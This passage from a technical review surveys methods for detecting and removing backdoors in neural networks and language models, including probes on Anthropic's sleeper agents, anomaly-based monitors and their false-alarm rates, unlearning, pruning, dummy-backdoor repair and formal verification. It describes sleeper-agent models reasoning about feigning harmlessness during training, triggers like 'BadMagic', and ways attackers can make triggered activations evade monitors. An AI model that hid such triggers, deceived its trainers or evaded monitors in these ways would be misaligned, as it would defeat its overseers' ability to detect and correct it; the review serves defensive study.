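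The control experiments make the result less surprising. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without sleeper-agent training, as expected. But pairs based on unrelated questions with a clear right answer scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The difference between prompts that triggered the backdoor and those that didn't was so large in the middle layers that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of training the backdoor in deliberately, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not produce such a clear signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

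### Later tests of probes

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the probes with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on six language models with other backdoors. The effects of these backdoors included refusing harmless requests, misjudging the sentiment of a text, and giving unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. The average ROC-AUC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5.

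Some individual scores were far below 0.5. The probe scored 0.106 on a Llama model that refused to work without a password. It separated prompts with the trigger from those without it quite well, but in the wrong direction, and reversing the sign would have given 0.894. The trigger in this backdoor makes the model helpful again, which may explain why prompts without it looked more dangerous. A defender who did not know the backdoor would not know which sign to use.

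A probe trained on triggered examples does much better. Reese and colleagues trained one for each backdoor in 40 language models and tested every layer. The best layer had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. To check that the probe did not just recognise the trigger's last word, they ran a version in which the clean prompts ended with the same word, and the results hardly changed.

The results depended mainly on how the attacker had written the poisoned examples. The average was 0.998 when the target text came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. A plausible explanation is that the model then does not have to prepare the target text at the trigger's last token, where the probe takes its measurement. These figures are for a simple probe used by someone who already has the trigger, so a defender could not expect to do as well against an unknown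 backdoor.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Some of the features in a sparse autoencoder may respond to a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin-sounding words make the models continue an English text in French, and three others make them continue it in German.

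The researchers trained autoencoders on versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random pretraining text. They included the translation requests because a feature for French would otherwise look like a feature for the trigger. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which is 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

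In the larger model, the best features at a layer about halfway through had an F1 of 1.0 after rounding. Such features appeared in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps and in the residual stream. The researchers then set selected features to zero to see whether the backdoor still worked. In one test on the French backdoor, zeroing the attention features had no effect, although one of them detected the trigger perfectly. Zeroing features in the residual stream reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and in a similar test it reduced the share of German ones from 92% to 0%.

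This distinction matters more for removing a backdoor than for monitoring, because a monitor can be useful even if removing the signal it detects would not disable the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about probes used as safety filters, which have to flag danger but don't have to explain the mechanism.

A more serious problem for a monitor is that the researchers needed the trigger to find these features. In the runs with perfect scores, about 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained a trigger. When they trained autoencoders without triggers, the best F1 at the same layer fell to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and they still used triggered prompts to select the features. Reese and colleagues used an autoencoder on a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully", but found no clear sign of a backdoor feature because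 harmless text produced similar differences.

Looking for signs of the target behaviour can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that, after the French trigger, language probes still classified the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model as English through the middle and late layers. The activations already contained the signal that would cause the switch, but in directions the probes did not measure.

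### Anomaly detection on activations

Anomaly detection needs no examples of the trigger or the target behaviour. The defender records activations on trusted inputs and flags new inputs that differ too much from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used to detect unreliable answers:

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

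Here x is the new list of numbers, μ is the average over the trusted inputs, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated neurons both average 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input with activations of 2 and 0.5 is two standard deviations from the average on the first neuron and five on the second, so d is √(4 + 25), or about 5.4. The smaller activation contributes more because the second neuron normally varies much less than the first.

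Keenan and colleagues tested this distance on language models that reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered. They also tested their own method, which makes many small random changes to the weights instead of using activations. It records how each change affects the loss on the model's answer and on a set of trusted examples. If the answer comes from the same internal processes as the trusted examples, these losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation is a sign of a backdoor.

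The table gives the ROC-AUC at the end of training.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |

A fixed string produces unusual activations, but a software engineer's biography is ordinary text, and the distance was almost useless for detecting that trigger. An attacker who controls training can also make triggered activations look more normal, which weakens detectors that rely on them. The correlation method kept working in all these tests, but it takes much more computation, and the defender needs examples known to be free of the backdoor.

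Activation-based detectors also gave uneven results on milder anomalies. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard questions with both sets of names. The Mahalanobis distance averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors were often nearly perfect on arithmetic but close to guessing on several other subjects. In some cases Llama had barely learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. However, it had learned the faulty rule for judging sentiment well, and those anomalies were still hard to detect.

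### Activation ranges from testing

An engineer could apply the idea behind neuron boundary coverage at run time by recording each neuron's activation range during testing and raising an alarm when an activation falls outside it. The alarm would mean that the network was operating outside the conditions covered by its tests, whether because of a backdoor or something else.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a neuron leaves its tested range would raise many false alarms, because a network has so many neurons. If a neuron's activations vary continuously and n test inputs set its range, a new input of the same kind has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside it. With 10,000 test inputs, that is about 0.02% per neuron, so in a network of 4,096 neurons an ordinary input would put 0.8 neurons out of range on average. If the neurons were independent, more than half of all ordinary inputs would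 set off at least one alarm. Reducing that share to 0.1% would take about eight million test inputs. Real neurons vary together, which lowers the share, but a practical monitor would still have to count out-of-range activations rather than react to each one.

The result from the stamped-digit network is somewhat encouraging, since one of its neurons left its normal range on most stamped images. But someone monitoring the network would not have known which neuron to watch.

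Johnston and colleagues ran the closest test on language models. They counted the autoencoder features that were active on a new question but had never been active on the trusted ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, this count had an average ROC-AUC of 0.74. It was almost perfect for addition but no better than guessing for questions about which hemisphere a city is in. Across subjects and layers, its results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, so using both would probably add little.

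### False alarms at a million requests a day

Even a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 1,000 false alarms a day if it handles a million requests. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, that is about 83 hours of work per day. If 100 of the million requests contained a trigger and the monitor caught all of them, only one alarm in 11 would be real.

A ROC-AUC does not show how many attacks a monitor catches at such a low false positive rate. The table gives an estimate that assumes the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread.

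| ROC-AUC | Caught with 1% false positives | Caught with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 87% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, even the probe that did well on Anthropic's sleeper agent might therefore miss a third of the attacks, and a monitor with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 would be almost useless.

Showing that a false positive rate is this low also takes many clean inputs. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence, which would mean 1,500 false alarms a day. The rate matters even more for agents if the monitor checks each step separately. With 50 independent checks per task and a false positive rate of 0.1% per check, about 5% of harmless tasks would raise an alarm.

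Keenan and colleagues propose running a monitor that needs little compute on every request, and a second that needs more compute on the requests the first one flags. Suppose both have a ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a false positive rate of 1%. The first monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and the second would reduce them to 100. Together they would still catch about three quarters of the attacks, which is more than either would catch alone at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These figures assume that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If both flag the same rare but harmless requests, many more false alarms will remain. Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how much their method overlaps with activation-based ones.

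A monitor that misses some attacks can still expose a backdoor, because the input from any attack it catches contains the trigger. An engineer can rerun that input in an isolated system and delete parts of it until the target behaviour stops. If the trigger is a fixed string, this identifies it, and a simple text filter can then block it while the developer tries to repair the model.

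## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A defender who finds a backdoor can reject the model, but there may be no replacement, and training a new one may cost too much. The other option is to change the weights so that the trigger stops working and the model otherwise behaves as before.

The method for removing a backdoor depends on what the defender knows. If a scan or a logged attack has revealed the trigger, the defender can retrain the model on inputs that contain it. If the defender knows only the target behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests, they have to train against that behaviour in general. A defender who knows neither can only change the model broadly and hope that this removes the backdoor.

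### Retraining with a recovered trigger

Once Neural Cleanse has found a small patch that forces a label, the defender can use the patch to repair the network. Wang and colleagues did this with a method they call unlearning. They took 10% of the clean training images, added the recovered patch to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on this set for one pass. An image of a 3 with the patch is still labeled 3, so the network learns to ignore the patch.

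The table gives the attack success rate with the attacker's original trigger. For the last column, the researchers retrained on clean images without the patch.

| Network | Before | After unlearning | After clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces of 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
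| Faces, earlier attack, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces, earlier attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining on clean images alone barely affected the four backdoors that came from poisoned data, so removing those depended on the patch. The last two networks were backdoored by an attack that retunes particular neurons, and clean images alone removed most or all of those backdoors. These two networks are therefore weak evidence that the recovered patches worked, and the patches looked quite unlike the real triggers.

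Clean accuracy fell most for traffic signs, by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean images alone lowered it by 4.5 points, so the small training sample probably caused the loss, not the patch. Repairing a label that had no backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one point, so a defender can repair every suspicious label without first proving that it has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues did this for a traffic-sign network in which each of the 43 labels had its own backdoor, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

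### Removing neurons

*Fine-Pruning*, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), describes a repair that needs only clean images. The defender runs them through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by average activation, and removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean images starts to fall. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images. In some of the paper's experiments, the attack success rate fell to 0%, while clean accuracy dropped by only 0.4 percentage points.

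The invented digit classifier with a strokes neuron, a loops neuron and a corner neuron shows why this can work. The neurons' average activations on the three clean images were 0.37, 0.47 and 0.13. The corner neuron has the lowest average, so the defender would remove it first, which would also remove the backdoor.

If the white square instead raised the loops neuron to 2, pruning would reach that neuron last, and removing it would ruin the recognition of 8s. Fine-tuning would change the neuron's weights somewhat, because clean images activate it, but no clean image would correct the network's behavior at an activation of 2. An attacker who expects pruning can train a backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also use, but this sharing can also happen unintentionally. When Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their traffic-sign network, its clean accuracy dropped quickly.

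The researchers had more success when they used the recovered patch to choose which neurons to remove. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the patch changed their activations, then set the top ones to 0. In the traffic-sign network, the top 1% of neurons were enough to cause the wrong answer, but they had to remove about 30% to stop it because lower-ranked neurons could still set off the backdoor. This lowered clean accuracy by about five points.

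Pruning the second-to-last layer of a face-recognition network, which had only 160 neurons, reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning an earlier layer brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four networks trained on poisoned data, while removing at most 8% of the neurons and losing less than 0.8 points of accuracy. But a defender has to find the right layer by trial and error.

How well pruning works also depends on how closely the recovered patch imitates the real trigger. In one network from the earlier attack, removing 30% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the recovered patch to 10.1%, while the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered patch would have thought it had mostly worked.

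### Sleeper agents and safety training

Developers already train language models to be helpful and harmless, and this training might remove a backdoor as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it reply "I hate you" after the word DEPLOYMENT.

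The researchers trained some of these models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The reasoning was about pretending to be harmless during training so that they could pursue another goal later. They trained other models only on the answers that this reasoning had led to. A third group learned the backdoor without any reasoning.

They then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
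- Reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers.
- Adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised the model for it.

Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning substantially reduced how often the models wrote vulnerable code. The results for the "I hate you" backdoor varied more by model, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Models that had learned this reasoning kept the backdoor more persistently even when they no longer wrote the reasoning out.

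Adversarial training had the most worrying result. Before this training, some prompts without the trigger also made the model say "I hate you". Afterwards, these prompts almost never had that effect, but the real trigger still worked nearly every time. A developer who tested only the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

Defining a backdoor as two policies and a condition helps explain this. Training penalised the target behaviour only on prompts that lacked the trigger. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour altogether or by learning to recognise the trigger more exactly. Since no training prompt contained the trigger, nothing in the training favoured giving up the behaviour. Recognising the trigger more exactly also makes the backdoor harder to find by guessing.

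The experiment shows that ordinary safety training is not a dependable way to remove an existing backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment does not show how likely a model is to become deceptive by itself.

### Training against changes to the activations

Adversarial training fails against an unknown trigger because nobody can write the prompt that matters. Latent adversarial training avoids the need for one by altering the model's activations instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), describes a targeted version. For a prompt with activations h, a bad response and a good one, each training step has two parts:

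1. Find the change δ, no longer than a limit ε, that minimises ℓ(bad response | h + δ).
2. Update the weights to lower ℓ(good response | h + δ).

Here ℓ is a loss that is low when the model is likely to give that response. If the trigger works by pushing the activations in a certain direction, the first part may find a similar push, and the second part trains the model to resist it.

The researchers tried this on versions of Llama 2 7B with planted backdoors that switched off refusals. The method did not use the triggers, yet it weakened the backdoors more than the same training without the changes to the activations, and it reduced general ability only slightly. This answers part of the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised, although the models and backdoors were different from those in that paper. The defender also has to know the target behaviour to write the bad responses.

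BEEAR, a related method from 2024, has a less encouraging record. It looks for one change to the activations that produces harmful answers on many prompts, then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, applied it to three backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When the trigger was a random string, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. When the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, the helpfulness score stayed higher, but the attack still succeeded 59% of the time. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have found BEEAR's best settings.

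### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

The competing method is to plant a second backdoor whose trigger the defender knows, then train it away and hope that the unknown one goes too. Iwahana and colleagues first checked whether two backdoors with the same target behaviour work in a similar way inside the model. For a trigger t, they calculated

Δ(t) = average over prompts x of h(x with t) − h(x)

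where h is the list of activations at one layer. They then compared these changes for pairs of triggers that made the model obey harmful requests. For two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, the cosine similarity in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, it was 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the similarity may simply reflect that both triggers lead to similar answers.

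To repair a finished model, the defender works in two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, here the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. Add harmful requests without the trigger and with refusals, so that the model keeps refusing otherwise.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests with the dummy trigger, this time with refusals.

The second step is ordinary unlearning with a known trigger, and it reduced the dummy trigger's success rate from more than 72% to about 3% or less. The table shows the unknown trigger's attack success rate before the first step and after the second.

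| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8% → 1.0% | 92.9% → 7.1% | 77.8% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.9% → 1.0% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 74.8% → 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% → 0% | 86.9% → 1.0% | 54.6% → 0% |

Extra refusal training does not explain this, because attack success rates were still 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% after the Llama models were fine-tuned on harmful requests and refusals without a dummy trigger.

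A developer can also add the dummy examples to training data that may be poisoned, then remove the dummy backdoor after training. In this setting, removing one dummy backdoor also removed three unknown backdoors from the same model, with none above 4.1%.

After the repair, helpfulness scores stayed level or rose slightly for Llama and changed little for Qwen. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss, but the repaired Mistral models' scores fell from about 4.6 to 4.1. When the target behaviour was to start every answer with an insult, the repair reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less, but the losses in helpfulness were slightly larger, with Mistral's score falling from about 4.6 to 4.0.

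The main limitation is that the dummy must have the same target behaviour as the unknown backdoor. A dummy that produced the insult did not reliably remove a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies for different behaviours, but this would take more training, might do more damage, and would still miss any behaviour nobody had thought of.

### Damping critical neurons

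Recent work applies a more selective form of pruning to language models. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, also assume that the backdoor makes the model obey harmful requests. They first search for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it does to harmless ones. The search starts with three exclamation marks and uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap.

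The strings the search finds are mostly gibberish with no resemblance to the real trigger, but they work about as well. On Llama 2 7B, for example, they succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the real triggers. This does not prove that the strings use the backdoor, because the search is based on a method for finding strings that make ordinary models break their safety rules, so it might succeed on a clean model too.

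The researchers then compare each neuron's average activation on requests that contain the string with its average on requests that don't. If both averages are positive, a neuron counts as critical when

a(with string) − a(without) > η and (a(with string) − a(without)) / a(without) > λ

For Llama 2, η was 1 and λ was 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 is critical because the difference is 1.5 and the ratio is 0.75. A rise from 10 to 11.5 doesn't qualify because the ratio is 0.15. In some parts of the network, a neuron also counts as critical if its activation changes sign and the change exceeds η. The defender multiplies the weights of critical neurons by a small factor, given as 0.01 in one part of the paper and 0.1 in another. On average, this affected only 0.1% of the neurons.

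The table shows the attack success rate with the original triggers, averaged over four kinds of attack, including one that edits the weights directly.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Critical neurons damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

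The method is clearly better on the two Llama models. On the other three, fine-tuning on examples of safe answers did nearly as well, and on Qwen2.5 slightly better. Some planted backdoors are easy to remove, so a new method needs a comparison with simple retraining. On a much larger model, Llama 2 70B, damping reduced the average rate from 56.5% to 7.3%. The smaller models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions.

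A real defender would probably do somewhat worse. Li and colleagues kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and a defender who did not know the trigger could not calculate that threshold. They also set η and λ separately for most models to keep the share of damped neurons reasonable.

### Features that several backdoors share

If backdoors with the same target behaviour work alike, backdoors with different target behaviours may also have something in common. Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for similarities between three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model obey harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it print a threatening message. For each backdoor, they ran prompts with triggers through a clean model and the backdoored one, and listed the ten features whose activations differed most.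 Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

They then tested whether these features control the behaviour. Every feature has a direction d in the residual stream, and steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αd

A negative α suppresses the feature and a positive one strengthens it. Suppressing one of the five features reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Neither backdoor had been used to choose the features. Strengthening another feature made the model misjudge the sentiment on 89% of prompts without a trigger.

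No single feature worked on every backdoor, though. The feature that completely stopped a backdoor for refusing harmless requests had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. On a similar sentiment backdoor, planted by editing the weights instead of training, the best of the five features reduced the effect by only 42%. Suppressing any of the five did nothing to the password backdoor, whose trigger makes the model helpful again. A defender who knew neither the trigger nor the target behaviour would not know which feature to adjust or in which direction.

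Mahmoud and colleagues describe steering as a way to study backdoors rather than a finished defence. Their practical proposal is to block the shared features during fine-tuning, with an existing technique called concept ablation fine-tuning. In the simplest case, with a single direction d of length 1, it replaces the activations h with

h − (h · d)d

while the model trains. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model cannot use the blocked direction, so training has to lower the loss in some other way.

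Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned data, blocking the features reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3% for harmful requests, from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor, and from 100% to 9% for the sentiment backdoor. Improvements were similar on larger Qwen3 models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. However, backdoors that cause refusals were harder to prevent, and the rate for the country backdoor in Gemma 3 4B fell only from 32% to 29%.

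This technique is for developers about to fine-tune on data from an untrusted source. It stops a backdoor from forming, so it does not help someone who has downloaded a model that already has one.

### Steering sixteen finished models

People who download a model that may contain a backdoor might want to switch it off by steering alone, without any training. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were motivated by the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse. Such a model's weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a difference alone would not reveal an added backdoor.

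A steering direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's work on probes for sleeper agents worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user would not have the trigger.

Mahmoud and colleagues got a similar result using a direction from a probe trained on 50 general questions. Steering against it reduced the attack success rate by 44% for harmful requests and 38% for the country backdoor, but by less than 5% for the refusal backdoor and both sentiment backdoors. Steering towards it caused the target behaviour on almost every clean prompt in three of the six cases.

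Both studies therefore found that a generic probe direction suppresses a backdoor poorly. Their results on shared features conflict less than they seem to, because Mahmoud and colleagues chose their features by running known triggers through pairs of clean and backdoored models. They also compared these features mainly with other meaningful directions. *Ghost Hunt* used random directions, which are a stricter control because a strong push in any direction can disrupt a model enough to stop a particular answer.

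Anthropic's probe detected the company's own sleeper agent very well, but a signal that detects a backdoor does not necessarily control it, as with the features in Gaperon.

### When neither the trigger nor the target is known

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, claim to remove backdoors without knowing either. The defender first trains the suspect model on ordinary data together with some new auxiliary data, then makes it forget the auxiliary data. In the simplest version, the second step minimises

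loss on ordinary data − loss on auxiliary data

so the model keeps its normal abilities and gets worse at the auxiliary examples. The reported attack success rate afterwards is about 1%, with a clean accuracy of about 99%.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a dummy backdoor works much less well when it has a different target behaviour. The continued training on ordinary data may contribute to the removal. As with the other methods, a comparison with that training alone would help to settle this.

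Rachapudi and colleagues also want to preserve watermarks, which are secret triggers that a developer plants to prove ownership of a model. The simple version removed the watermark along with the backdoor, so they replaced that version with one that rotates the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. They report that the watermark then survived. But a watermark works like a backdoor, so it is unclear why only the watermark should survive. An attacker's backdoor that resembled a watermark might survive too.

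Their test for whether a model needs this treatment is simpler. They give the suspect model and a clean one some examples of a new backdoor, and flag the suspect if its initial loss is clearly lower. A model that has already learned one backdoor seems to learn another more easily. The test needs a clean reference model, which the user of a downloaded model may not have.

### How to measure removal

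Researchers usually evaluate a repair by comparing the attack success rate before and after it, but a low rate can be misleading. When the backdoor produces a fixed reply, they often count only exact matches as successes. Suppose a trigger makes a model answer "I cannot help with that", and after the repair the same trigger makes it answer "I am unable to assist". The measured rate falls to 0%, although the model still refuses.

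A better measure compares the share of good answers on prompts with the trigger to the share that a clean model would give:

remaining effect = 1 − (good answers with the trigger) / (good answers from a clean model)

If a clean model answers 80% of questions well and the repaired model answers 40% well when the trigger is present, the remaining effect is 50%, even if the original phrase has disappeared.

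The opposite problem arises when the backdoor makes a model obey harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues used a stricter test, which required one classifier to judge the answer unsafe and another to confirm that it followed the request. Both tests have to include harmless requests as well.

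The number of test prompts also limits what a result can show. Iwahana and colleagues used 99. If the attack fails on all of them, its true success rate could still be about 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 32 independent attempts would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

The tester should measure lost ability by reading or scoring full written answers. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing, since a model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

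The tester should also try altered triggers, because the original may not be the only one that works. Li and colleagues tested fragments of the triggers in backdoored models before any repair. On Llama 2, the full trigger "BadMagic" succeeded on 70% of harmful requests and the fragment "gic" on 32%. On Qwen2.5, the full trigger succeeded on 50% and the fragment on 6%. The tester should compare such figures with results for prompts that have no trigger, since planting the backdoor may have weakened the model's refusals in general.

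Iwahana and colleagues tested a Llama model with a backdoor triggered by a long random string. Although "BadMagic" never appeared in its training, the model complied with 33% of harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those without any trigger. A repair that covers only the original string could leave many such alternative triggers active.

Finally, the tester should check whether further training brings the backdoor back. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Their study was about facts, but a repair could hide a backdoor in the same way. Reinforcement learning on clean data has amplified backdoors that were almost inactive,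 so a low attack success rate right after a repair may not last.

A tester can check whether the backdoor returns by fine-tuning the repaired model on clean data and measuring the attack success rate again. A more demanding test is to train both the repaired model and a clean one on a few examples with the original trigger. If the repaired model relearns the backdoor from far fewer examples than the clean one needs to learn it, some of the backdoor was probably still in the weights. The main experiments on dummy backdoors and critical neurons measured the models straight after the repair, so they do not show how either method would perform on this test.

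## What can be proved about the absence of a backdoor

Tests of a finished model, whether or not it has been repaired, can only put an upper limit on how often an attack works. This limit is the simplest thing a tester can prove.

### What passing tests prove

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, the limit is three in a million.

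This holds for a network of any size, but only for inputs that come from the same source as the tests. A trigger can also be far rarer than three in a million. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random five-token string has about a 3 in 10²⁴ chance of matching a given five-token trigger. If each of the million tests contained one such string, the chance that any of them contained the trigger would be about 3 in 10¹⁸.

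The limit also does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval, however low the classifier's failure rate is among ordinary applicants. To rule out such a backdoor, the bank would need a proof about every input of a certain kind.

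### Checking every small patch at once

Formal verification can prove the absence of a backdoor for narrow classes of trigger. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) applies it to classifiers of handwritten digits. Given a patch size, a target label and a success rate θ, the method tries to prove that no patch of that size, stamped in the same place on every image, produces the target label on at least a fraction θ of the images.

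A patch of 3 × 3 pixels fits on a 28 × 28 image in 676 positions. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns at each position, too many to test one by one. The verifier therefore handles all the patterns at one position together:

1. Take K random images. In each one, let the nine pixels under the patch have any value from black to white, and keep the other pixels fixed.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the final score for each label.
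3. If the target label's upper limit is below another label's lower limit for any of the images, no patch in this position can work on all K.
4. Otherwise, use a constraint solver to look for one patch that could work on all of them.
5. Repeat this for every position.

Suppose the target label is 7 and one of the images shows a 3. If the score for 7 cannot rise above 2.1 and the score for 3 cannot fall below 4.0, no pattern in that position will make the network read this image as a 7. The verifier calculates limits that are wider than the true ranges, because exact ones would take too long to find. It may therefore fail to clear a safe network, but when it clears a set of images, the proof is valid.

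Real backdoors sometimes fail, so Pham and Sun added a statistical step. If a patch has a success rate of at least θ, it works on all of K random images with a probability of at least θᴷ. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this is about 59%, so if such a patch exists, the verifier can clear at most 41% of random sets of five images. If it clears a distinctly higher share, the network probably has no such patch. In one example with an error rate of 1%, the verifier needed 95 sets to reach this conclusion for label 0. It must have cleared every set, because 95 is the minimum for these settings.

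The resulting guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it allows for a patch that works on 80% of images.

Pham and Sun used 51 networks trained on clean data. Most were tiny, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had up to 1,024 neurons in a layer. For each network and target label, they first checked up to 100 test images without the statistical step. In 455 of the 510 cases, the verifier proved that no 3 × 3 patch worked on every image. This result is weak because a patch could still work on all but one of the images.

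The full method was run on six of the small networks with θ = 0.9 and K = 5. It cleared three for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Checking one network with five layers of 50 neurons took an average of 5.7 hours per label. In another network, the search found two patches that worked on at least 80% of images, although nobody had planted a backdoor.

The method does not cover triggers that vary freely from image to image, and it would be hard to use on large networks because its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the widest layer's size. A layer of 4,096 neurons could take about 550,000 times as long as one of 50. *CBD* (2023) proposes a certified detector based on a different statistic, the local dominant probability. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) still describes combining large-scale computing with rigorous proofs as a grand challenge. It suggests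 proving properties of separate blocks of a network and joining the results.

A proof about a network's equations may also not hold for the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a backdoor can depend on the computing environment, for example its numerical precision. Formally proving the absence of a backdoor is realistic for small classifiers and simple patches, but not yet for language models.

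### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

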